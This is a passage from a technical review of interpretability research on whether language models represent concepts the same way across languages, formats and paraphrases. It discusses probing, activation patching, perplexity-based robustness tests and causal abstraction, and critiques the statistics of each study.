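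The table gives Yuan and Su's main results for the full set of activations. They trained the probe to identify the concept from one form and tested it on another, where chance accuracy was 5.6%. "Overlap" is the share, averaged over layers, of the ten most likely next tokens that stayed the same when they replaced the whole internal state with the state for the same concept in another form.

| Model | RSA, concept | RSA, form | Probe on a new form | Overlap, English into maths | Overlap, English into Chinese | Overlap, English into Python |
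|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Form explains far more of the distances between representations than concept does, yet a probe trained on one form works on another much better than chance. This is roughly what we would expect from the stretched code. The layer where the RSA score for concept peaked varied by model, from layer 8 of 32 in Mistral to layer 21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

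Some of the transfer may have simpler explanations. A problem about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 presumably contains those two numbers in every form, so a probe could use them. The forms also aren't always equivalent. In the published example, the English version is about rain and wet ground, the mathematical version contains only P and Q, and the Python version defines a function called "modus_ponens", which gives away the answer.

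Yuan and Su attribute the low overlap for Python to a divide between declarative forms, which state how things are, and procedural forms, which give instructions. But English and Chinese are both declarative, and they overlap much less than English and mathematics do. The measure counts next tokens, and a model given Chinese text should predict more Chinese, so a low overlap may reflect what text is likely to follow more than a difference in the concept.

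Yuan and Su then tried to isolate the shared code. At each layer they averaged the activations for each concept over all its forms and instances, which gave 18 averages. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the ten directions along which these averages spread out most. Within those ten directions the RSA score for concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the score for form fell to 0.12 or less.

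They also patched only these ten directions, leaving the rest of the state alone:

*h*_patched = *h*_target + *B*ᵀ*B*(*h*_source − *h*_target),

where the rows of *B* are the ten directions. The overlap in next tokens was 90% to 96%, compared with 60% to 74% for the ten directions of greatest overall variation and 44% to 56% for the whole state. Yuan and Su take this as evidence that the ten directions carry concepts in a form that works across formats.

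However, ten random directions scored about 99%. A high overlap can mean either that the replacement was compatible with the new format or that it changed nothing important. Yuan and Su reply that deleting their ten directions alters the output. In every model, though, this has a smaller effect than deleting five directions that separate the formats. A more informative experiment would patch in the ten directions from a different concept and check whether the output changes to match that concept, as Dumas and colleagues did with "book" and "lemon". The exact percentages are also in doubt, because for all five models the reported average lies above its 95% confidence interval.

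### Directions that ignore paraphrases

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, give the most explicit method for separating meaning from wording within one language. It starts from a single sentence, the anchor, and has five steps:

1. Record the last token's activations *z* for the anchor at some layer. One anchor is "What is the official language of France?"
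2. Do the same for paraphrases ("Which language holds official status in France?") and for sentences with a different meaning ("What is the national currency of France?"), and subtract the anchor's activations from each. This gives a set of differences Δ*z* for paraphrases and another for changes of meaning.
3. Summarise each set in a covariance matrix. For *n* paraphrases this is *S*_sp = (1/*n*) Σ Δ*z* Δ*z*ᵀ, and *S*_sc is the same thing for the changes of meaning. For any direction *v* of length 1, *v*ᵀ*S*_sp*v* is the average squared distance that paraphrasing moves the representation along *v*.
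4. Solve *S*_sc*v* = λ(*S*_sp + ε*I*)*v*. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each solution is a direction *v* with a score λ, equal to its movement under changes of meaning divided by its movement under paraphrase (plus ε).
5. Keep the directions with the largest λ, usually 32 of them, and split each representation into the part along these directions and the remainder.

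With "The cup is on the table" as the anchor in the stretched code, the paraphrase moves only the second activation, by 6, and the change of meaning moves only the first, by 2. The second activation therefore scores λ = 0 and the first scores 4/ε, which is very large. The method keeps the first activation, which is exactly the meaning *c*.

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this method to 1,400 anchors, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 variants that changed the meaning, in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They used half of each anchor's sentences to find the directions and the other half to test them. In the Llama 3 example they plot, λ grew with depth, and the separation was strongest in the middle and later layers.

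Finding such directions does not show that the model uses them, so the researchers also replaced one part of the anchor's state with the same part from another sentence and left the other part alone. They measured the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The table gives the range over the nine models at the four layers with the largest λ. The figures for unrelated topics come from three of the anchors.

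| Part replaced | From a paraphrase | From a sentence with a different meaning | From an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 chosen directions | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 | 0.974–0.991 |
| Everything else | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 | 0.014–0.105 |

Replacing the chosen directions with those from a different meaning changed the output eight to ten times as much as replacing them with those from a paraphrase. In the remaining thousands of dimensions, meaning made no consistent difference. This pattern appeared in all nine models, and using one direction instead of 32 gave nearly the same results. But the effect depended heavily on the layer. At layer 3 in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, replacing the chosen directions with those from a different meaning produced a divergence of less than 0.002.

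The second row fits the method less well. Replacing the remainder with a paraphrase's remainder changed the output about three times as much as replacing the chosen directions did. It should have changed almost nothing if the remainder held only wording irrelevant to the answer. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that some meaning is left in the remainder. Strangely, a remainder from an unrelated topic disturbed the output less than one from a paraphrase, and they do not explain why.

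### The circularity objection

The method selects directions in which paraphrases barely move the representation, so its stability in those directions is unsurprising.

The number of dimensions makes this problem worse. Most of the nine models have 4,096 activations per layer, and Dasgupta and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each anchor to find the directions. The differences between an anchor and its ten paraphrases span at most ten dimensions. Along the remaining 4,086 or more, the paraphrases do not differ from the anchor, so only ε limits the size of λ. The method would find directions with very large λ even if the labels "paraphrase" and "change of meaning" were shuffled at random. A large λ is therefore not evidence of a concept, for much the same reason that a plane separating a few hundred sentences is not.

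The results on held-out paraphrases answer this version of the objection. Activations along the directions had to stay about the same across ten paraphrases that were not used to choose the directions, and to shift with ten new changes of meaning. Directions chosen from shuffled labels would not be expected to do both. The interventions also show that the model's output depends on the activations along these directions. The selection did not guarantee this either, since it used only the activations.

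But the held-out paraphrases belong to the same anchor, and every anchor gets its own directions. In the flipped code, the anchor "The cup is on the table" is at (1, 3) and its paraphrase is at (−1, −3). The method picks the direction on which these two points coincide, which is three times the first activation minus the second. Both "cup on top" sentences score 0 on it, and the "table on top" sentences score −6 and 6. With "The table is on the cup" as the anchor, the method picks three times the first activation plus the second, and both "table on top" sentences score 0. So each anchor has a direction on which its paraphrases score the same and sentences with a different meaning score differently, and more paraphrases in the same two word orders would not alter that. Yet a probe trained on one word order in this code is always wrong about the other.

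The results of Dasgupta and colleagues are good evidence that models keep a sentence's meaning steady across its paraphrases, but not that a model represents a concept the same way in different sentences. They say their framework is local and does not assume one set of directions for all sentences. Testing for a shared representation would mean finding directions with one anchor sentence and applying them to another that involves the same concept.

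The directions may also track topic words rather than meaning. In the published examples, small changes of meaning usually change a key word ("language" becomes "currency", "hunting" becomes "sleeping"), while the paraphrases mostly keep that word or use a close synonym, so directions that tracked only topic words would pass the test. Denning and colleagues' reversed sentences, which keep every word but swap the roles, would be a harder test. Dasgupta and colleagues included role reversals in a small additional set, but for that set they report only how the distances divide between the two parts of the representation, not what happens to the output.

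Yuan and Su face the same objection, because they chose their ten directions to separate the concepts on which they first measured the improvement. They responded by finding the directions with nine of the 18 concepts and testing them on the other nine. In the three models for which they give detailed figures, the RSA score for the new concepts was 0.28 to 0.33, and a probe identified the concept correctly 29% to 36% of the time. Chance would be 5.6% if the probe chose among all 18 concepts, or 11% if it chose among only the nine new ones, so its accuracy was well above chance either way. The directions evidently capture something more general than the concepts used to find them, although they work less well on new ones.

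The language experiments largely avoid this problem. Dumas and colleagues averaged whole states instead of selecting directions, and Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their selected features before measuring the effects of the swaps. In both cases the model also produced a specific predicted word, such as the Chinese word for "book", whereas a KL divergence measures only how much the output changed. The evidence across languages is therefore the strongest part of the case, even though it covers the simplest concepts.

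### Why training would produce shared codes, and why they are imperfect

The argument from economy gives us reason to think a network would benefit from a common code, but not that training will find one. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out when training does find one, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. Their measure of abstraction, α, is the parallelism score for two contexts. It is 1 for the stretched code and −1 for the flipped code.

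Their network has no nonlinear steps and learns about two properties with two values each. They use shape and colour, but meaning *c* and wording *f* work the same way. A representation can contain a part that depends on *c* alone, a part that depends on *f* alone, and a part that depends on the product *cf*. Only the product makes the code for meaning change with the wording. If ν is the strength of the *cf* part divided by the strength of the *c* part, then

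α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

Let ν_x be this ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the outputs that the network has to learn. After long training, the network's own ratio settles at the geometric mean of the two:

α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Abstraction becomes perfect if either ratio is 0. For example, if meaning and wording are separate in the required outputs, the network learns a perfectly consistent code no matter how much the inputs mix the two. Yang and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier proof that networks trained to label each property separately reach perfect abstraction in their last layer.

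Language models learn from a less convenient target, because the next word often depends on both meaning and language, as "large" and "grand" do. Suppose there are two meanings and two languages, and each of the four combinations has its own word, with all four words equally similar to one another. Then ν_y = 1. If the inputs are four equally unrelated words, ν_x = 1 as well, and the formula gives α = 0, which means no common code. Seeing the same content in many forms is therefore not enough to produce a common code. The inputs or the targets must already have some similarity across forms, for instance if translations of a sentence tend to be followed by translations of the same continuation. This qualifies the argument from economy, although real text probably has plenty of such regularities.

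The theory also predicts that abstraction can rise and then fall during training. Early on, each part of the representation grows in proportion to its current size and to its strength in the inputs and targets. If the *c* part is stronger there than the *cf* part, it grows first and α climbs above its final value. α then falls as the *cf* part catches up. The smaller the network's initial weights, the closer α gets to 1 and the longer it stays there, so training may well stop while the representation still looks perfectly abstract. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. They observe that abstraction seldom becomes perfect in realistic settings.

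Adding layers makes the final representation more abstract if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. With α = 0 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, the formula for deep networks gives a final α of 0.5 with one hidden layer and about 0.76 with nine. Nonlinear steps have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues prove for two common types of nonlinearity that activations are never more abstract after the step than before it.

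How much imperfect abstraction matters depends on how well separated the meanings are. For a probe trained in one context and tested in another, Yang and colleagues derive the approximate error rate

Φ(−α *d* / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *d* is the distance between the two meanings in the new context and σ is the spread of the representations along the probe's direction. If *d* is four times σ, the error is about 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5 and 50% when α = 0. The formula assumes that someone has already moved the probe's threshold to suit the new context.

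The exact solutions cover only two properties and a simple training objective, so they can explain how a shared code might arise in a language model but cannot show that it arose that way. Yang and colleagues tested one prediction in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from 2026. For each of 18 language pairs, they took 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", and checked whether the step from one language to the other has the same direction for every word. Removing the nonlinear step just before the final activations made the directions more parallel for all 18 language pairs. Probes also transferred at least as well for 17 of them, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

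## The case that internal representations follow the wording

The evidence for shared representations comes mostly from common words, good translations and fluent paraphrases. Models have presumably seen such text many times in training, so a critic can attribute the stability of their representations to familiar wording. Researchers have found two patterns that this explanation predicts. A model's internal states separate meanings less well as the wording moves away from the training data, and texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning have representations that are closer together than those of a sentence and its paraphrase.

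### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' internal states separate true statements from false ones as the wording becomes stranger. They studied ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Of their four data sets, True-False contains short factual sentences about topics such as cities and animals, and the other three contain questions. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. They joined each question to one of its candidate answers and counted the pair as true if the answer was right.

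They altered the statements in five ways:

- **Typos:** between one and five random changes of a character.
- **Punctuation noise:** a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. At the highest level, "The cup is on the table" might become "The c,up is; on t.he ta!ble".
- **Inverted word order:** "On the table the cup is", in the manner of Yoda in *Star Wars*.
- **Negation:** "The cup is not on the table", which reverses the truth of the statement.
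- **Translation:** machine translation into French and Spanish.

To put these changes on one scale of unfamiliarity, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens *u*₁ … *u*_N,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁ … *u*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Typos raise perplexity because they break familiar words into unlikely pieces. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could compare perplexity with how often a statement's six-token sequences occur there. Across the versions of True-False the correlation was −0.69, which makes perplexity a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity.

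They tested each version of the data in three ways. The first two used a linear probe and a small neural network, each taking the last token's activations as input. They trained both from scratch on each altered version, which affects how to interpret a failure. The third test, P(True), used the model's output. They gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

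On the original True-False sentences, P(True) and the two activation probes each had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUC fell as perplexity rose. In the plots for this model, the slope of AUC on perplexity was −0.64 for P(True), and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes (the paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about which probe has which slope). The table gives slopes and standard errors for the neural-network probe in six of the ten models.

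| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 ± 0.18 | −0.45 ± 0.13 | −0.47 ± 0.15 | −0.40 ± 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
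| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

The contrast between Gemma-3 4B (−0.07) and Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53) comes from the plot comparing model families on True-False. Across all ten models and four data sets, 38 of the 40 slopes for this probe are negative, and 32 are more than two standard errors below zero.

Llama 3.1 8B's representations were no more robust on questions it answered correctly. The researchers compared the MMLU questions that the model got right in the ordinary benchmark with the full set. AUC was higher on the correctly answered questions but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for the full set using the neural-network probe, and −0.67 against −0.59 using P(True). This is the most troubling result for anyone who treats a good exam score as a sign that a model has the concept.

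### What the slopes can and cannot show

Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised but don't say how they standardised them. The usual method is to divide both variables by their standard deviations. This makes the slope a correlation, which cannot be lower than −1, yet they report a slope of −5.30. The slopes cannot be plain changes in AUC per unit of perplexity either, because AUC only ranges from 0 to 1. They would make sense as percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity.

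If so, a slope depends on how much perplexity changes as well as on how much AUC falls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average perplexity of the unaltered questions is 6.3 in high-school US history and 19.3 in electrical engineering. If noise doubled both and lowered AUC by 10 points in each, the slopes would be −1.6 and −0.5, even though AUC fell by the same amount. The reported slopes are −1.80 and −0.20, so the difference in starting perplexity could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. This may be one reason why better-represented topics often degrade faster, which surprised the researchers.

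The scale may also have changed between plots. The slope for the neural-network probe on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B is −1.76 in the comparison of data sets but −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions. For P(True), the slopes are −1.95 and −0.59. The slopes in each pair differ by a factor of about 3.3, which looks more like a change of units or perplexity range than a different result.

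Comparing slopes between models is risky because larger models usually predict text better. Their perplexity may therefore cover a narrower range, in which case the same loss of AUC would give a steeper slope. Size alone can't explain steep slopes, though, since OLMo 7B Base's slope on True-False is nearly as steep as the 70-billion-parameter Llama's.

Comparing tests of the same model is safer because the perplexities are the same. For Llama 3.1 70B on True-False, the slope is −1.53 for the neural-network probe but only −0.37 for P(True). Unfamiliar wording degraded the model's own judgements much less than the probe's, so the model must have kept information that the probe missed. The probe may have missed it because the researchers tried only six of the model's 80 layers, and none between layer 28 and the last eight. They also picked the best layer using the clean text and kept it for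 the altered text, although a model might need more layers to process typos.

Gemma's flat slopes are hard to interpret too. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four data sets. This could mean the probe is perfectly robust, but a probe stuck at chance would give the same result. The researchers left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of sizes because of a similar problem, since it started at an AUC of only 0.59 and had little room to fall.

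### Lost information or reliance on form

Some of the alterations may have removed information the model needed. A single typo can turn "Iran" into "Iraq" and make a true statement false while it is still labeled true. If alterations reversed the truth of a share *q* of the true statements and the same share of the false ones, even a perfect judge would have an AUC of only 1 − *q*.

Most typos make a word harder to read without reversing the statement, which lowers a perfect judge's AUC less than a reversal would. Suppose a share *q* of the statements become unreadable and the judge gives them all a neutral score, below the readable true statements and above the readable false ones. The judge then has to guess only when both statements in a true-false pair are unreadable, so the AUC is 1 − *q*²/2. With half of the statements unreadable, the AUC would still be 0.875, and it would fall to 0.75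 only when about 71% were unreadable. A real probe would do worse on unreadable statements, but lost information explains a large fall in AUC only if the noise made most of the statements unreadable or changed the meaning of many of them.

Haller and colleagues had no people judge the altered statements, so they did not test whether readers could still understand them. The sentence about the cup is still readable with punctuation after every fifth character, and most people would probably know whether it was true. If so, the decline under punctuation noise reflects something about the models. However, a person could fail to judge a short sentence with five typos.

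Inverted word order is the better evidence because it keeps every word. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell as perplexity rose for inverted sentences, as it did for typos and punctuation. The researchers say that unusual but natural paraphrases would be a more realistic test, but are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

Translation lowered AUC in the same plot without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, cannot be the only cause of the decline. The result also seems to conflict with experiments by Dumas and colleagues that found shared representations of words such as "book" across languages, but both findings can hold if a model represents "capital city" the same way in French and English yet retrieves fewer facts when given French text. Machine translation errors could also have contributed to the decline.

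Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but did not change the AUC of either activation probe. Information about truth is evidently still available in negated sentences, but because the probes were retrained, the code for it may have reversed without affecting their AUC.

These probes may also not detect truth at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. A model uses much the same internal process to produce a falsehood from a learned association as it does to recall a fact. On this account, a typo in a city's name could lower AUC by preventing the model from recalling anything about the city, without changing its concept of truth, if it has one.

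### When the words agree and the meanings differ

A test that leaves the text clean and sets wording against meaning avoids the problem of lost information. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, use triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p* and a lexical distractor *d*. They rescale each representation to length 1 and measure the straight-line distance *D* between each pair. This gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, because *D*² = 2 − 2cos. The model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate at a layer is the share of triplets on which this happens:

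SR = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*D*(*a*, *p*) < min{*D*(*a*, *d*), *D*(*p*, *d*)}],

where *n* is the number of triplets and **1**[ ] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one in three.

For the sentences about the cup, the anchor is "The cup is on the table", the paraphrase is "On the table stands the cup", and the distractor is "The table is on the cup". The imaginary codes give these distances:

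| Code | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to distractor | Paraphrase to distractor | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.20 | 1.99 | 2.00 | yes |
| Stretched | 1.90 | 0.63 | 2.00 | no |
| Flipped | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.90 | no |

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter embedding model built on Gemma 3. Developers train embedding models specifically to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

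Their triplets come from two collections. CounterFact consists of unfinished statements of fact, and its distractors usually name a different person or thing. One anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The researchers used 5,000 CounterFact items, which gave 125,000 triplets. SugarCrepe++ has 4,752 image captions, with distractors that swap or replace an object, an attribute or a relation. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside".

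The ordinary language models sometimes failed to separate paraphrases from distractors at every depth. Deeper layers were more reliable, and instruction tuning helped in the second half of the network but made little difference in the first. On SugarCrepe++, even the deeper layers often failed.

Success on CounterFact was generally higher when the researchers averaged over all tokens than when they used only the last token. They suggest that a single token carries too little of the sentence's context. There may be a simpler reason. In the example about Justin Fleming, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to", so comparing last tokens means comparing the anchor with the same word in the distractor but a different word in the paraphrase.

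The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but a model can succeed there just by detecting that a name has changed, and a name is part of the wording. On SugarCrepe++, the same models did best when the caption's main object changed. They struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. For example, "open pizza boxes" became "closed pizza boxes", and a child who held a spoon and looked at a cupcake now held the cupcake and looked at the spoon. Training for similarity of meaning had not removed the problem. The cup and table example belongs to this harder group, because the distractor keeps both objects and reverses the relation between them.

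SugarCrepe++ has a strict scoring rule, because changing one word must move the representation further than rewording the whole caption does. Rizwan and colleagues did not ask people to rate the captions, and a person might reasonably say that a scene with open pizza boxes is very similar to one with closed boxes.

Denning and colleagues provide a human baseline for exchanged roles, from 117 people. These people rated a passive version of "The lawyer saved the author" about as similar to the original as "The attorney rescued the writer". They rated the reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer", no more similar to the original than a reversed sentence that also had new words and a passive verb. So people meet the standard that the models fail, at least for roles. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers compared people's considered ratings, which are outputs, with distances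 between the models' internal states. The distances between patterns of activity in a reader's brain might also follow the wording.

### The dip in the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues found that, with averaged tokens, success on the triplet test often dipped at about 40% to 60% of a model's depth and then recovered. This is less orderly than the common picture of language models, in which representations change gradually from words in early layers to meaning in later ones.

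A linear probe trained at each layer to identify the input token did very well in the first layers and worst around the middle, and then partly recovered. Performance also dipped on standard tasks such as classifying or retrieving texts by meaning, but not on clustering or re-ranking texts. In two versions of Gemma 3 12B, the accuracy of a linear probe that identified the sense of a word dipped too.

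The dip complicates the claim that wording dominates. If prominent wording caused the failures, they should be most frequent in the layers where word identity is easiest to read, but they peak where it is hardest. The more likely problem in the middle layers is that meaning is poorly organised. Rizwan and colleagues come close to this view when they describe these layers as a transition in which the signals for form and meaning are both weak.

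They also measured prompt entropy, which is low when the representations of a prompt's tokens lie along a few shared directions and high when they spread out evenly. In the ordinary models, entropy was lowest near the dip. Earlier work had associated this compressed stage with the best representations, but in these models the representations improved only after entropy began to rise. Compression is unlikely to be the whole cause of the dip, though, because the embedding model built on Gemma had a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant.

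At roughly the same depths (layers 12 to 16 of 32), Dumas and colleagues could change the language of Llama 2's answer without changing the concept. The models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a layer can score badly on closeness and still carry a concept in a form that later layers can use.

### Closeness and decodability

The triplet test measures closeness. Decoding does not require closeness, as the stretched code shows, so a defender of shared codes can accept every failure on the test without giving up that view. Results for words with several senses support this. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activations for 407 ambiguous English words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It used pairs with the same word in two senses (a river "bank" and a lending "bank") and pairs with different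 words for one meaning.

In every model, sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. Dividing this difference by the full range, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense, gives a ratio that is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if only the word contributes. The ratio was 0.45 in Llama 2 70B, and in GPT-2 it fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29.

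The effect persisted in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-410M, where 18% to 36% of the features active for ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. Quadrupling the dictionary size for GPT-2 made almost no difference.

Yet a linear classifier that used all of GPT-2's neurons identified the right sense 88% of the time on a separate set of 20 words. It was still right 84% of the time when it used only the neurons that distinguished the senses poorly, so part of this accuracy may come from some senses being much more common than others.

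Ait Hou and Hwa also located the influence of the word in a small part of the representation. For 62 words, they took the difference between the average activations for the word and for its synonym, then found the main directions in which these differences vary. Removing 20 directions from GPT-2 and Pythia-1B shrank the advantage of shared words by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems unless it also holds for words not used to choose the directions. The 62 differences span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 deletes most of what separates these words from their synonyms and makes the result nearly guaranteed.

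Denning and colleagues' result leaves open whether a suitable probe could read the roles in their sentences from the layer activations. The roles looked like an exception because a linear classifier found little trace of them, but that classifier had to use the difference between two sentences' representations to decide whether the sentences had the same roles. In the compact code, the difference in the first activation is 0 when the meanings match and either 2 or −2 when they are opposite, so no single threshold separates matching pairs from opposite ones. The classifier could therefore fail even on a model that represented the roles perfectly, unless the order of the sentences in each pair revealed the answer. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two representations end to end, but a linear classifier has the same difficulty with that input.

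### Consequences for editing a model

Closeness between representations matters in practice even when the meaning can be decoded from them. Developers sometimes correct a fact by changing a model's parameters directly, and they want other facts to stay the same. Rizwan and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit to make 2,000 such edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, then tested the model on facts they had not edited. For each edit, one set of prompts kept the wording of the edited prompt but changed the name, and another set asked about the same unedited facts in very different words.

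The edits changed the most likely next token for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the reworded ones. One of the new answers for the same kind of fact appeared among the 50 most likely tokens for 8.5% of the former and 4.3% of the latter. Both sets cover the same facts, so the gap most likely comes from the wording. However, another language model wrote the reworded prompts to strict rules, and they may also lead to different continuations.

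When Ait Hou and Hwa edited the model's prediction for one sense of a word, leaving alone the neurons that respond to the word in all its senses slightly raised their score for sparing the other sense, from 0.519 to 0.540. Shared wording also explains only a small part of the damage that Rizwan and colleagues measured, since the edits changed the top prediction for almost half of the prompts that shared little wording with them.

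## The case that a stable representation must also be used

A model could represent a concept the same way in every wording without that representation affecting its behavior. Suppose a model used the code (*cf*, 3*f*, *c*), which is the flipped code with the meaning added as a third activation. Its later layers could compute which object is on top from the first two activations alone, because those have the same sign exactly when the cup is on top. A probe could read the meaning perfectly from the third activation in any word order. But if no later layer uses that activation, an experimenter could reverse its sign without changing the model's answers.

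Some researchers and philosophers would say that having the third activation amounts to recording a concept, not possessing it. Concepts support inference, and an activation can't do that if nothing in the model uses it. We also attribute concepts to people partly to explain what they do, and an unused activation doesn't help explain what a model does. A developer who monitored the third activation would learn what the sentence meant, which they could have learned by reading the sentence, but not how the model would answer.

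### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. A model can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

The beliefs that a probe reads out should be accurate, meaning mostly true on questions the model can be expected to know about. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it does well, and mostly false beliefs could not explain that. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because on a test set of settled facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts and added negated sentences to the data. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after training the probes on some other negated sentences.

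A model's beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they are roughly consistent with one another and don't change when a sentence is reworded. A model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should believe "the dog is to the left of the cup" equally strongly. The same method of reading beliefs should work on logical combinations, such as two sentences joined by "and".

**Uniformity** means that one way of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If a direction for truth reverses between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count it as two ways of decoding. The flipped code would therefore fail if it reversed between subjects instead of between word orders. They describe uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since better methods might one day find beliefs that a model stores in different places for different subjects.

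The model should rely on the representation when it generates text, as a person relies on a belief. In one imagined example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the change is evidence that the model uses the representation.

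An activation could satisfy accuracy, coherence and uniformity perfectly even if the rest of the model never used it, which is the case for requiring use as well as stability. Use is also the hardest criterion to test. If an experimenter changes the grammatical representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Beliefs don't have such a fixed effect on what a model writes. A model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

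A model can have the concept of one thing being on another without being committed to any particular statement. But if it answers questions about a scene, its answers should depend on its representation of what is on what.

### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of dependence precise. It compares two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. The high-level model is an algorithm that a person can understand. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations and a rule for translating their values into values of that variable. Activations outside these groups are ignored.

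Their worked example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (*Y*₁), whether the second pair matches (*Y*₂), and whether *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are equal. To test whether a network does the same, an experimenter performs an **interchange intervention**:

1. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Here *Y*₁ is true and *Y*₂ is false, so the answer is "false".
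2. Choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here *Y*₁ is false and *Y*₂ is true, so the answer is again "false".
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give *Y*₂ the value it had for the source. Both variables are now true, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true".
4. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the source's activations for the group aligned with *Y*₂. See whether the network's answer also becomes "true".

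Neither input produces "true" by itself. If the network switches to "true", the copied activations must carry the result of the second comparison, and the network must combine it with the first. This is activation patching with a specific prediction about the result. The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of interventions for which the prediction holds:

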